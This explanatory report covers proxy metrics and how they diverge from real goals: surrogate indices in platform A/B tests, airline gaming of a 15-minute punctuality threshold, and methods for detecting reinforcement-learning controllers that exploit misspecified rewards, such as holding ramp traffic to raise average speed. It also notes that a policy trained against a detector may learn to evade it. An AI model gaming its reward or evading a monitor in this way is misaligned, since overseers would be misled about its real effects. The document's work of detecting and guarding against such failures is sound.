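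The index is E[Y | S, X], the expected long-term outcome Y for a person with short-term measures S and earlier characteristics X. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. The experiment must assign people to versions fairly, which randomisation ensures. Prentice's condition must hold for the short-term measures taken together. The relation between those measures and the outcome must be the same in the historical data as in the experiment.

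Adding more measures makes it more plausible that they capture the whole effect. But free time would still distort the predictions unless the company could measure it. In the streaming example, an index built from viewing hours would estimate a gain of 15 points instead of a loss of 5.

Permanent changes are also difficult to evaluate because they continue to affect people after the experiment ends. Two weeks of data can't include a change's effects in week 20. Sigerson and colleagues also warn that an index often gives a much narrower margin of error than the outcome itself would, because the margin doesn't account for errors in the index's assumptions.

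The method can still work well. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index with actual revenue after an 18-month wait. After the first month of data, the index and actual revenue gave indistinguishable estimates of the effect. A targeting rule that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice.

### Launch decisions in 200 Netflix tests

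Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked whether Netflix would have made the same decisions with less data. The tests compared 1,098 new versions of its personalisation algorithms with existing ones. For each new version, the researchers used 14 days of data to predict the average of a daily measure over 63 days, then compared the prediction with the actual result.

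The two methods reached the same statistical conclusion about 95 per cent of the time. However, about 79 per cent of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, so an analyst who called every version insignificant would have matched them that often. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The index found no significant effect for about 86.5 per cent of versions, so the methods must have disagreed on at least 7.5 per cent, more than the roughly 5 per cent implied by the reported agreement.

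The launch decisions are more informative. If Netflix had launched every version with a significant positive effect on the index, 79 per cent of those launches would also have passed the 63-day test. They would have included 65 per cent of all the versions that passed that test, and none with a significantly negative 63-day effect. Zhang and colleagues argue that the missed launches are worth accepting, because shorter tests would let Netflix run up to four times as many, and it would need only about 53 per cent more to make up for the missed launches. This assumes that the ideas in the extra tests would be equally good.

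This is good evidence for using two weeks of data in place of two months, but it is a limited test of a proxy. The first 14 days are part of the 63-day average, so some agreement is automatic. Both measures also track the same quantity, so their agreement cannot show whether that quantity is worth raising.

### Separating real effects from shared noise

A company with many past experiments can test a proxy by comparing experiments instead of users. It can plot each experiment as a point, with the effect on the proxy on one axis and the effect on the outcome on the other. If changes that raised the proxy also tended to raise the outcome, the proxy looks useful.

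This plot can also mislead. If chance puts slightly more enthusiastic users in the new version's group, the proxy and the outcome both rise in that group even if the change did nothing. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with simulated experiments. The true effects have a correlation of 0.2, and the noise has a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects, so the measured effects have a correlation of about 0.53. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves and measure the effect on the proxy in one half and on the outcome in the other, because the halves share the true effects but not the noise.

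Tripuraneni and colleagues instead use a statistical model to estimate how much of the variation between experiments is real. They then define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

quality = r / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true proxy effects)

Let r be the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome. Suppose proxy A has r = 0.9 and a variance ratio of 8, while proxy B has r = 0.6 and a ratio of 0.44. A's quality is 0.9/3 = 0.3 and B's is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5, so B is better. In an experiment with 100 times as many users, the noise variance is 100 times smaller. A's quality is then 0.87 and B's is 0.60, so which proxy is better depends on the size of the experiment.

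The method combines several proxies, using weights that add up to one and give the combination the highest quality for an experiment of the planned size. Investors use the same calculation to balance return against risk. Two proxies that move together don't both get a large weight, just as an investor would avoid buying two nearly identical shares.

The test used 307 experiments from a recommendation system. Among the experiments in which the long-term outcome moved significantly, the proxy score in the table is the share where the proxy moved significantly in the same direction, minus the share where it moved significantly in the opposite direction.

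| Measure | Share of experiments with a significant effect | Proxy score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combination | 18% | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Combination chosen for its proxy score | 18% | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| First single proxy | 6% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Second single proxy | 37% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Third single proxy | 17% | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The new combination did best on the last two measures, but a quality of 0.30 is low. Under the model's assumptions, it means the proxy's measured effect and the true long-term effect have the same sign in only about 60 per cent of experiments. They should agree more often when the proxy's effect is statistically significant, which is when a company would act on it.

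### Sensitivity against agreement

In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025) study the same conflict between a measure's sensitivity and its correlation with the long-term outcome. They define sensitivity as the share of past experiments in which a measure changed significantly. Across 70 measures and over 300 experiments, the more sensitive measures tended to correlate less with the long-term outcome, the number of daily active users. The short-term number of daily active users was the least sensitive measure and had the highest correlation.

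A combination of measures is Pareto optimal if no other combination improves either sensitivity or correlation without making the other worse. To find these combinations, the researchers divide the range of sensitivity into 14 bands and search each band for the weights that give the highest correlation. The mathematics doesn't determine which of these combinations to use, so the company has to choose one.

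Zito and colleagues tested their chosen proxy on more than 500 experiments from the following six months. It was 8.5 times as sensitive as the short-term number of daily users. When the long-term number moved significantly, the proxy also did in 72 per cent of cases, compared with about 40 per cent for the short-term number. The proxy never moved significantly in the wrong direction in these experiments, although they had seen this in under 1 per cent of experiments in other analyses.

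A test on later experiments is much stronger evidence than a good fit to old ones. But these agreement figures cover only experiments in which the long-term number moved significantly. A proxy that is 8.5 times as sensitive will also move in many experiments where the long-term number did not move significantly, and nobody can tell which of those movements were false alarms. Zito and colleagues report that following the proxy in such cases improved the long-term number on average.

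Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues (2024), in *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them*, count three kinds of error separately at the short-video platforms ShareChat and Moj. They count false alarms in dummy experiments where both groups get the same version, missed effects in experiments with substantial changes, and wrong directions in experiments whose result the company had confirmed. Three common proxies, including time spent, never pointed in the wrong direction. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because even after 100 experiments without a wrong direction, the true rate could be as high as about 3 per cent.

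Average agreement can also hide groups of users for whom a proxy fails. *PROXIMA* (2026) describes a method for finding them.

### Blending the proxy with the outcome

In many experiments the company can observe the long-term metric, but too imprecisely to rely on it. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes deciding on a weighted average of the two measured effects:

blend = a × effect on the proxy + (1 − a) × effect on the north star

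The company launches a change if the blend is significantly above zero. The weights that produce the largest expected gain in the north star are approximately proportional to

(Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ

Σ describes how much the true effects on the two metrics vary and move together across experiments. Γ is the part of Σ that relates each metric to the north star. Ω is the noise from individual users, n is the number of users in each group, and z is the threshold for significance. The term with Ω penalises noisy metrics. As n grows, this term shrinks towards zero and all the weight moves to the north star.

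To use the formula, a company estimates Σ and Ω from past experiments and calculates the weights. It drops any metric with a negative weight, repeats the calculation, and scales the remaining weights to add up to one. The approximation fails in small experiments, where a computer has to search for the best weights directly.

Chou's simulations show why relying on the proxy alone becomes riskier in large experiments. If a change raises clicks slightly but doesn't affect how much people watch, a small experiment may miss the rise in clicks. A large one measures clicks more precisely and will almost certainly detect the rise, so the company will launch a useless change.

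Chou applied the method to 15 Netflix tests of 50 new versions, using clicks as the proxy for plays. Clicks changed significantly for about 60 per cent of the versions and plays for about 25 per cent. The best blend gave clicks 52 per cent of the weight with 5 million users per group, the typical size. It gave clicks all the weight below about 2 million users and about 10 per cent at 25 million. The blend had a higher expected return than either metric alone at every size, but this was calculated from a model fitted to the same 15 tests, so Netflix would need new tests to confirm it. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes an earlier proxy that Netflix adopted after comparing launch rules on 123 past tests.

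### Experiments that run for months or years

All these methods need data from some long experiments. In a long-run holdout, a company launches a change but keeps a random group of users on the old version for months or years.

An early example is Google's long experiments on how users learn to ignore or notice search adverts, which Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang described in 2015. According to a summary by Sigerson and colleagues, the effects grew quickly at first and then levelled off, roughly along an exponential curve, but on mobile phones they were still growing after many weeks.

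An invented example shows how such learning can reverse a decision. Suppose extra adverts raise revenue by 5 per cent immediately, but users gradually learn to ignore adverts, which eventually reduces revenue by 8 per cent. If the loss after t days is 8 × (1 − e^(−t/60)) per cent, it is only 1.7 per cent after two weeks, so an experiment of that length shows a gain of 3.3 per cent. The measured effect turns negative after about day 59 and approaches minus 3 per cent.

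Real reversals have taken even longer to appear. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking, including one that demoted clickbait. After a month, these users had seen about 0.4 per cent more posts and other items than other users, but after two years they were less active. In another Facebook experiment, sending only relevant notifications reduced time spent at first but had increased it after a year. A two-month test like Netflix's might have missed both reversals.

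Most of the workshop's experts thought that such reversals were rare, and that publications overrepresent them because they are interesting. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could find no experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. But companies rarely run experiments long enough to detect a reversal. Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence is scarce, and that reversals are more likely for changes to content quality, pricing and aggressive ways of making money from games. Ranking systems routinely affect content quality, so the general rarity of reversals is less reassuring in their case.

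### Changes larger than those in the record

Past experiments mostly cover small changes, which is the main weakness of learning from them. Teams usually stop an experiment early if its effect is very large, whether good or bad, so few long experiments show large effects. Suppose 300 experiments each moved watch time by less than 1 per cent, and retention moved with it. Those results would provide little information about a new ranking system that raises watch time by 10 per cent, a change large enough that an extremal failure could occur.

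Small launches can also add up to a large change. Fifty launches that each raise watch time by 0.5 per cent together raise it by 28 per cent, even though each one is within the familiar range. Zito and colleagues recommend testing the combined effect with a holdout that covers all the launches based on the same proxy. They found some slightly harmful launches with their own holdouts. They also refit the proxy every five or six months.

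Optimisation can break the relation between a proxy and the long-term outcome even when the proxy moves only a little. One workshop participant described a hypothetical company that finds that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60. If a team then sends users a notification every seven days, engagement on day 7 goes up, but the reason it used to predict day 60 no longer applies. A similar risk arises when engineers train the ranking system itself on a measure that did well as a surrogate. Zito and colleagues did this with several measures and report that it improved users' long-term experience, but the training optimised those measures much harder than the experiments that had supported their use.

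A proxy's agreement with experimental results can fail abruptly, as it did in a study of a conversational assistant at Meta. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict from the assistant's replies whether the user would return within six hours. They used its score to predict how new versions of the assistant would affect engagement over seven days. In 286 earlier comparisons, the score had confidently predicted the wrong direction only eight times. The table shows later comparisons, with a separate row for those in which the two versions used models from different capability tiers.

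| Comparisons | Significant effects in the experiment | Score alone: right, wrong direction | Score with corrections: right, wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First later batch, different tiers (22) | 22 | 0, 22 | 22, 0 |
| Second later batch, different tiers (35) | 35 | 1, 31 | 33, 0 |
| Second later batch, same tier (78) | 33 | 23, 0 | 25, 0 |

The score worked moderately well for smaller changes within a tier and almost always failed between tiers. The corrected version combines the score with other information, including which model is in the higher tier. The researchers fixed the corrections before either batch ran, so this was a real test of them. However, they chose how to analyse the results afterwards, and many comparisons came from the same few experiments.

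The tier information corrected the directions, since removing it brought the errors back. The correction therefore relies on another past pattern, the usual relation between a model's tier and engagement. That pattern could fail too if a more capable assistant solved people's problems faster and they came back less often.

A proxy could predict engagement perfectly and still not show whether users benefit. Li and colleagues state that "engagement is not user welfare" and advise against using their proxy to decide launches. A return within six hours may mean that the assistant was useful or that its first answer didn't work. Past experiments that recorded only engagement can't distinguish the two, just as click records can't show which posts people wanted to see. The company would have to measure another outcome in some of its long experiments, for example by asking users a week later whether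 the assistant had solved their problem.

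## Detecting divergence in controllers and official records

Few organisations outside large online platforms have thousands of past experiments to test a surrogate against. The US logging mandate applied to nearly all truck drivers at once, so nobody could compare drivers randomly assigned to it with drivers who were exempt. Before a driving policy is used in real traffic, the team training it wants to know whether it blocks ramps. In such cases, analysts have to look for divergence in accident records, the shape of an official statistic or the policy's own behaviour.

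### An outcome the optimiser never sees

The most direct check is to compare records of the proxy, such as hard braking, with records of an outcome much closer to the goal, such as injuries, over time or between groups. Analysts suspect divergence if the proxy improves and the outcome doesn't. The check doesn't depend on how the proxy went wrong, so it can reveal any of the four types of failure, but it doesn't identify the cause.

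The check only works if the outcome plays no part in training, pay or rankings. Otherwise the optimiser works on both numbers, and their agreement is much weaker evidence. The outcome can also lose its independence gradually. If a company trains 20 versions of a planner on one simulator's score and keeps the version that does best in a second simulator, it has selected on the second score too. The chosen version's second score partly reflects luck and any faults in that simulator, so the company needs a third test. Similarly, designers who adjust a reward until the behaviour looks right, as most did in the audit of driving rewards, can no longer use their own judgement as an independent test.

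Rare outcomes are the main practical limit. If two driving systems have crash rates a and b, the distance each must cover to tell them apart is roughly

d = 7.8 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

This gives an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant difference at the usual 5 per cent level. It assumes that crashes happen independently and that both systems drive on similar roads.

| Crash rate of the first system | Distance each if the second has half the rate | Distance each if the second has a 20% lower rate |
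|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100,000 km | 4.7 million km | 35 million km |
| 1 per million km | 47 million km | 350 million km |
| 1 per 100 million km | 4.7 billion km | 35 billion km |

A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 100,000 km a year would need three and a half years to cover 350 million km. By then the developers would have replaced the software many times, so they tend to count more frequent events, such as near misses, which are themselves proxies.

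National records contain enough crashes, but changes in weather, freight volumes and other factors can hide an effect as small as the one forecast for the logging mandate.

### Clustering just inside a threshold

Many official proxies count the cases on one side of a threshold. To test such a proxy for gaming, an analyst needs the individual values, such as each flight's delay in minutes. Many small causes decide whether a flight is 14 or 15 minutes late, so the number of flights should change smoothly from one minute to the next. The analyst fits a curve to the counts away from the threshold and uses it to estimate the counts near the threshold. Any surplus over this estimate just inside the threshold is called excess mass.

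For example, the curve might predict 900 flights that are 14 minutes late, 860 that are 15 minutes late and 820 that are 16 minutes late, while the record shows 1,060, 750 and 770. The excess at 14 minutes is 160 flights, about five times the usual chance variation. The counts at 15 and 16 minutes are together 160 below the prediction, so about 160 flights probably moved across the threshold, either in reality or only in the record.

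The US Department of Transportation ranks airlines each month by the share of their flights that arrive less than 15 minutes late. Forbes, Lederman and Tombe (2015), in *Quality Disclosure Programs and Internal Organizational Practices*, found that airlines differed in how much they concentrated on flights near this threshold. An earlier draft, *Quality Disclosure and Gaming* (2011), describes a more precise test than a histogram. The researchers predicted each flight's arrival time by adding its median taxi time for the quarter to the time its wheels touched the runway. A plane that lands nine minutes behind schedule and normally taxis for six has a predicted delay of 15 minutes. They checked whether flights predicted to be just over the threshold reached the gate sooner than expected, compared with the same airline's other flights at the same airport on the same day.

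From February 1995, Continental Airlines paid employees $65 for every month it ranked in the top five. In the draft's results for the next few years, its flights with a predicted delay of 15 to 16 minutes had taxi times about 13 per cent, or 47 seconds, shorter than its flights predicted to be less than 10 minutes late. Flights with much longer delays had a smaller reduction, although their passengers had more to gain. TWA showed a similar pattern after it introduced a bonus in 1996, but not before. Three airlines that introduced bonuses after 2000 showed no such pattern, probably because they paid only for first or second place among 17 or more airlines.

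*Online Appendix to “Quality Disclosure Programs and Internal Organizational Practices”* gives results for all ten airlines from 1995 to 2000. Flights with a predicted delay of 16 to 17 minutes had to make up two minutes to count as on time. For each airline, a table shows how much more likely these flights were than those with a predicted delay under 10 minutes to arrive exactly two minutes earlier than predicted. The average chance of doing so was about 10 per cent at most airlines and 3 per cent at Southwest.

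| Airline | How it recorded arrivals | Bonus for ranking | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest | By hand | No | 13.7 |
| Continental | Both ways | Yes | 12.0 |
| TWA | Both ways | Yes | 11.9 |
| America West | By hand | No | 5.8 |
| Alaska | By hand | No | 4.9 |
| Delta | Both ways | No | 2.6 |
| Northwest, American, United and US Airways | Automatically | No | 1.2 to 2.4 |

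Analysts need to know how delays were recorded. Southwest's excess of 14-minute delays appears to have vanished once the airline switched to automatic recording, which suggests that staff had been writing down 14 minutes for flights that were really later. Staff also round to multiples of five, which makes a histogram uneven without any gaming, but rounding would raise the counts at 10 and 15 minutes, not 14.

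False records explain only part of the effect at Continental and TWA. Forbes and colleagues used how often a plane's reported delay was exactly zero to identify planes whose delays were probably recorded by hand. At Continental, these planes had an increase of 15.6 points, but the other planes still had an increase of 10.4, so ground crews probably did bring some flights to the gate faster.

The passengers on those flights gained a minute or two, while in the draft's simulations the airline could gain at least one place in the ranking. Forbes and colleagues found no evidence that other flights waited longer as a result, but couldn't rule it out.

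A clustering test misses any method that moves the whole distribution. *Quality disclosure when firms set their own quality targets* (Forbes, Lederman and Wither, 2019) points out that an airline chooses its own scheduled flight times and can improve its punctuality by lengthening them. If it adds ten minutes to every flight's schedule, the histogram moves left but stays smooth. The test also can't detect missing cases, such as the trains that British operators removed the night before, which only an adjusted cancellation score revealed. It doesn't work for a proxy without a threshold, such as average speed.

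### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

People can test a learned policy before measuring its effects if they have an acceptable policy to compare it with. After their on-ramp experiments, Pan and colleagues proposed a detector that starts from a trusted policy, one that people have checked and found adequate but not necessarily the best. In their tests, the trusted policy was a small or medium-sized network.

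The program runs the new policy in the simulator. At regular intervals, it calculates how likely the new policy and the trusted policy would each be to take each action in the same situation. It measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities, then takes the average or range of these distances over the run. If the result is large, the program flags the new policy as suspicious.

To test this, one of the researchers labelled each policy as acceptable or problematic by its true reward. The accuracy figures below give the chance that a detector ranks a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing. Both detectors use the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

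| Task and flaw in the proxy | Policies tested (problematic) | Average distance | Range of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-ramp, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| On-ramp, speed monitored only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| On-ramp, speed instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID restrictions, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 59.5% | 88.1% |

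The first two detectors each did well on some tasks but little better than guessing on another. A third detector, which averaged a different distance, scored only 45.2 per cent on the COVID task. Someone with a new task would not know which detector to trust.

The tests were also very small. In the first row, 7 problematic and 3 acceptable policies make 21 pairs, so the gap between 81.0 and 76.2 per cent is a single pair. Pan and colleagues left out policies with ambiguous labels, which probably made the task easier than it would be in practice.

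A more basic weakness is that the detector measures how much a policy's actions differ from the trusted policy's, which does not show whether the policy is harmful. A policy that drives much better than the trusted one also acts differently, so an engineer who rejected every unusual policy would reject improvements too. The detector can also miss small differences in action that add up to a long wait on the ramp.

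Later methods compare the situations that policies reach. The penalty methods for the on-ramp task, including the 2026 one by Liu and colleagues, already train a network to distinguish the new policy from the base policy, and its output could also serve as a warning. If a well-trained network, trained on equal amounts of both policies' behaviour, gives a 99 per cent probability that a situation comes from the new policy, that situation is about 99 times as common under the new policy. This should help detect long waits on a ramp. The network still can't tell whether a new situation is good or bad, but an engineer could review recordings to decide whether it is harmful.

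### Stopping before the true reward falls

Another approach is to stop training while the true reward is still rising. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use geometry to explain why this reward often rises at first and then falls. They treat each policy's occupancy measure as a point in space. The points the environment allows form a solid with flat faces. Each reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy earns more the further its point lies in that direction.

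Training on the proxy moves the policy roughly in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. Inside the solid, this is the proxy's own direction, so the true reward also rises if the two rewards point less than 90 degrees apart. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can't continue in that direction, so it moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

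A simplified on-ramp example shows both stages. A controller can give the highway f minutes of free flow, up to 10, and hold cars on the ramp for h minutes, up to 15. The proxy reward is 2f + h, because holding cars raises the average speed, and the true reward is 2f − h.

| Point in training | f | h | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free flow reaches its limit | 10 | 5 | 25 | 15 |
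| End | 10 | 15 | 35 | 5 |

In the first stage, the gain from freer flow outweighs the longer wait on the ramp. In the second, the controller can raise the proxy further only by holding the ramp cars longer.

The proxy also rises more slowly for each unit of movement in the second stage, and the stopping rule uses this. It requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops before the first step for which

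gain in proxy / distance moved < sin(θ) × ‖R‖

The arrow that represents the proxy has length ‖R‖, about 2.24 in the example. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit of distance in the first stage and 1 in the second. The actual angle is about 53 degrees, which makes the right-hand side 1.79, so the rule stops training after the first stage, when the true reward is 15. If the designer wrongly believed the angle was at most 20 degrees, the right-hand side would be 0.76. Training would continue to the end, and the true reward would fall to 5.

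Karwowski and colleagues prove that at least one true reward within the allowed angle would get worse below this limit, and that none would above it. Along the steepest route, the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases, so the danger grows as training continues.

They tested the account in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, with randomly generated rewards and proxies at varying angles to them. Across 30,400 runs, the true reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3 per cent. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it does not estimate how often proxies that people design will fail. The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case, but it gave up a lot of reward:

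| Environment | Average true reward lost by stopping |
|---|---|
| Random transitions between situations | 10% |
| Branching tree | 20 to 21% |
| Grid with rewards at the corners | 29 to 31% |
| Grid with a safe path | 41% |
| Grid with a cliff | 44% |

The rule gives up a lot of reward because it guards against a fall in every possible true reward within the angle, including many that would have kept rising. If the true reward in the example were the same as the proxy, the rule with a limit of 53 degrees would give up 10 of 35 points. About four runs in five had no fall to prevent, so the rule makes most sense where a fall would be much worse than a missed improvement.

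The rule would also be hard to apply to a real controller. Nobody can calculate the occupancy measure exactly for a large system, and someone has to supply θ, the limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle by paying for some measurements of the true reward, for instance from experts. If θ is set too low, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule.

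### Which failures each method can find

| Method | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out outcome | Yes, as a smaller gain than the proxy suggests | Yes, once harm has occurred | Yes | Yes, unless someone manipulates the outcome too |
| Clustering test | No | No | Only if cases move just across a threshold | Same as for causal failure |
| Comparison with a trusted policy | No | Often, if the behaviour is unusual | Only if the behaviour is unusual | Not designed for it |
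| Early stopping | Does not estimate the shortfall | Yes, if θ is high enough | Yes, if θ is high enough | No |

The airline example belongs in both the causal and adversarial columns. Recording a false arrival time is a causal failure because it changes the record but not the actual arrival time. It is also an adversarial failure if staff do it for the bonus or the ranking.

A published detector can become a target once a regulator acts on its results. Airlines had no reason to avoid a clump of arrivals 14 minutes late as long as only economists were looking for it. If the regulator began to fine airlines for such clumps, they could spread the arrivals they speed up over delays of 11 to 14 minutes, or lengthen their schedules. The 15-minute threshold would still distort the ranking, but the test would no longer detect it. The American Economic Association's *How do firms respond to quality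 disclosure requirements?* (2015) warns that publishing data on 30-minute delays could lead airlines to game that threshold too.

A learned policy can come to evade a detector without anyone intending it. Pan and colleagues suggest using their detector in training to remove unwanted behaviour, but warn that the policy would then optimise against it. Methods that penalise new situations already face this risk, because the penalty depends on a network's output, which was unreliable when the network had too little training.

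Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, discusses keeping a measure secret, choosing it at random or deciding on it afterwards. After each month ends, for example, a regulator could draw the lateness threshold at random from between 5 and 60 minutes. Cutting a minute from a 40-minute delay would then be as likely to help an airline's ranking as cutting one from a 15-minute delay. But passengers could not easily compare one month's ranking with the next. Manheim notes that secrecy makes a measure seem less fair, and that complicated or delayed measures may motivate people less.

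These drawbacks are smaller for a detector than for a target, because a detector doesn't have to motivate anyone. A regulator could publish the general method but withhold which routes or weeks it will check. An airline would still know that padding its schedules leaves no clump, so the regulator would also need to compare actual gate-to-gate times, which don't depend on the schedule.
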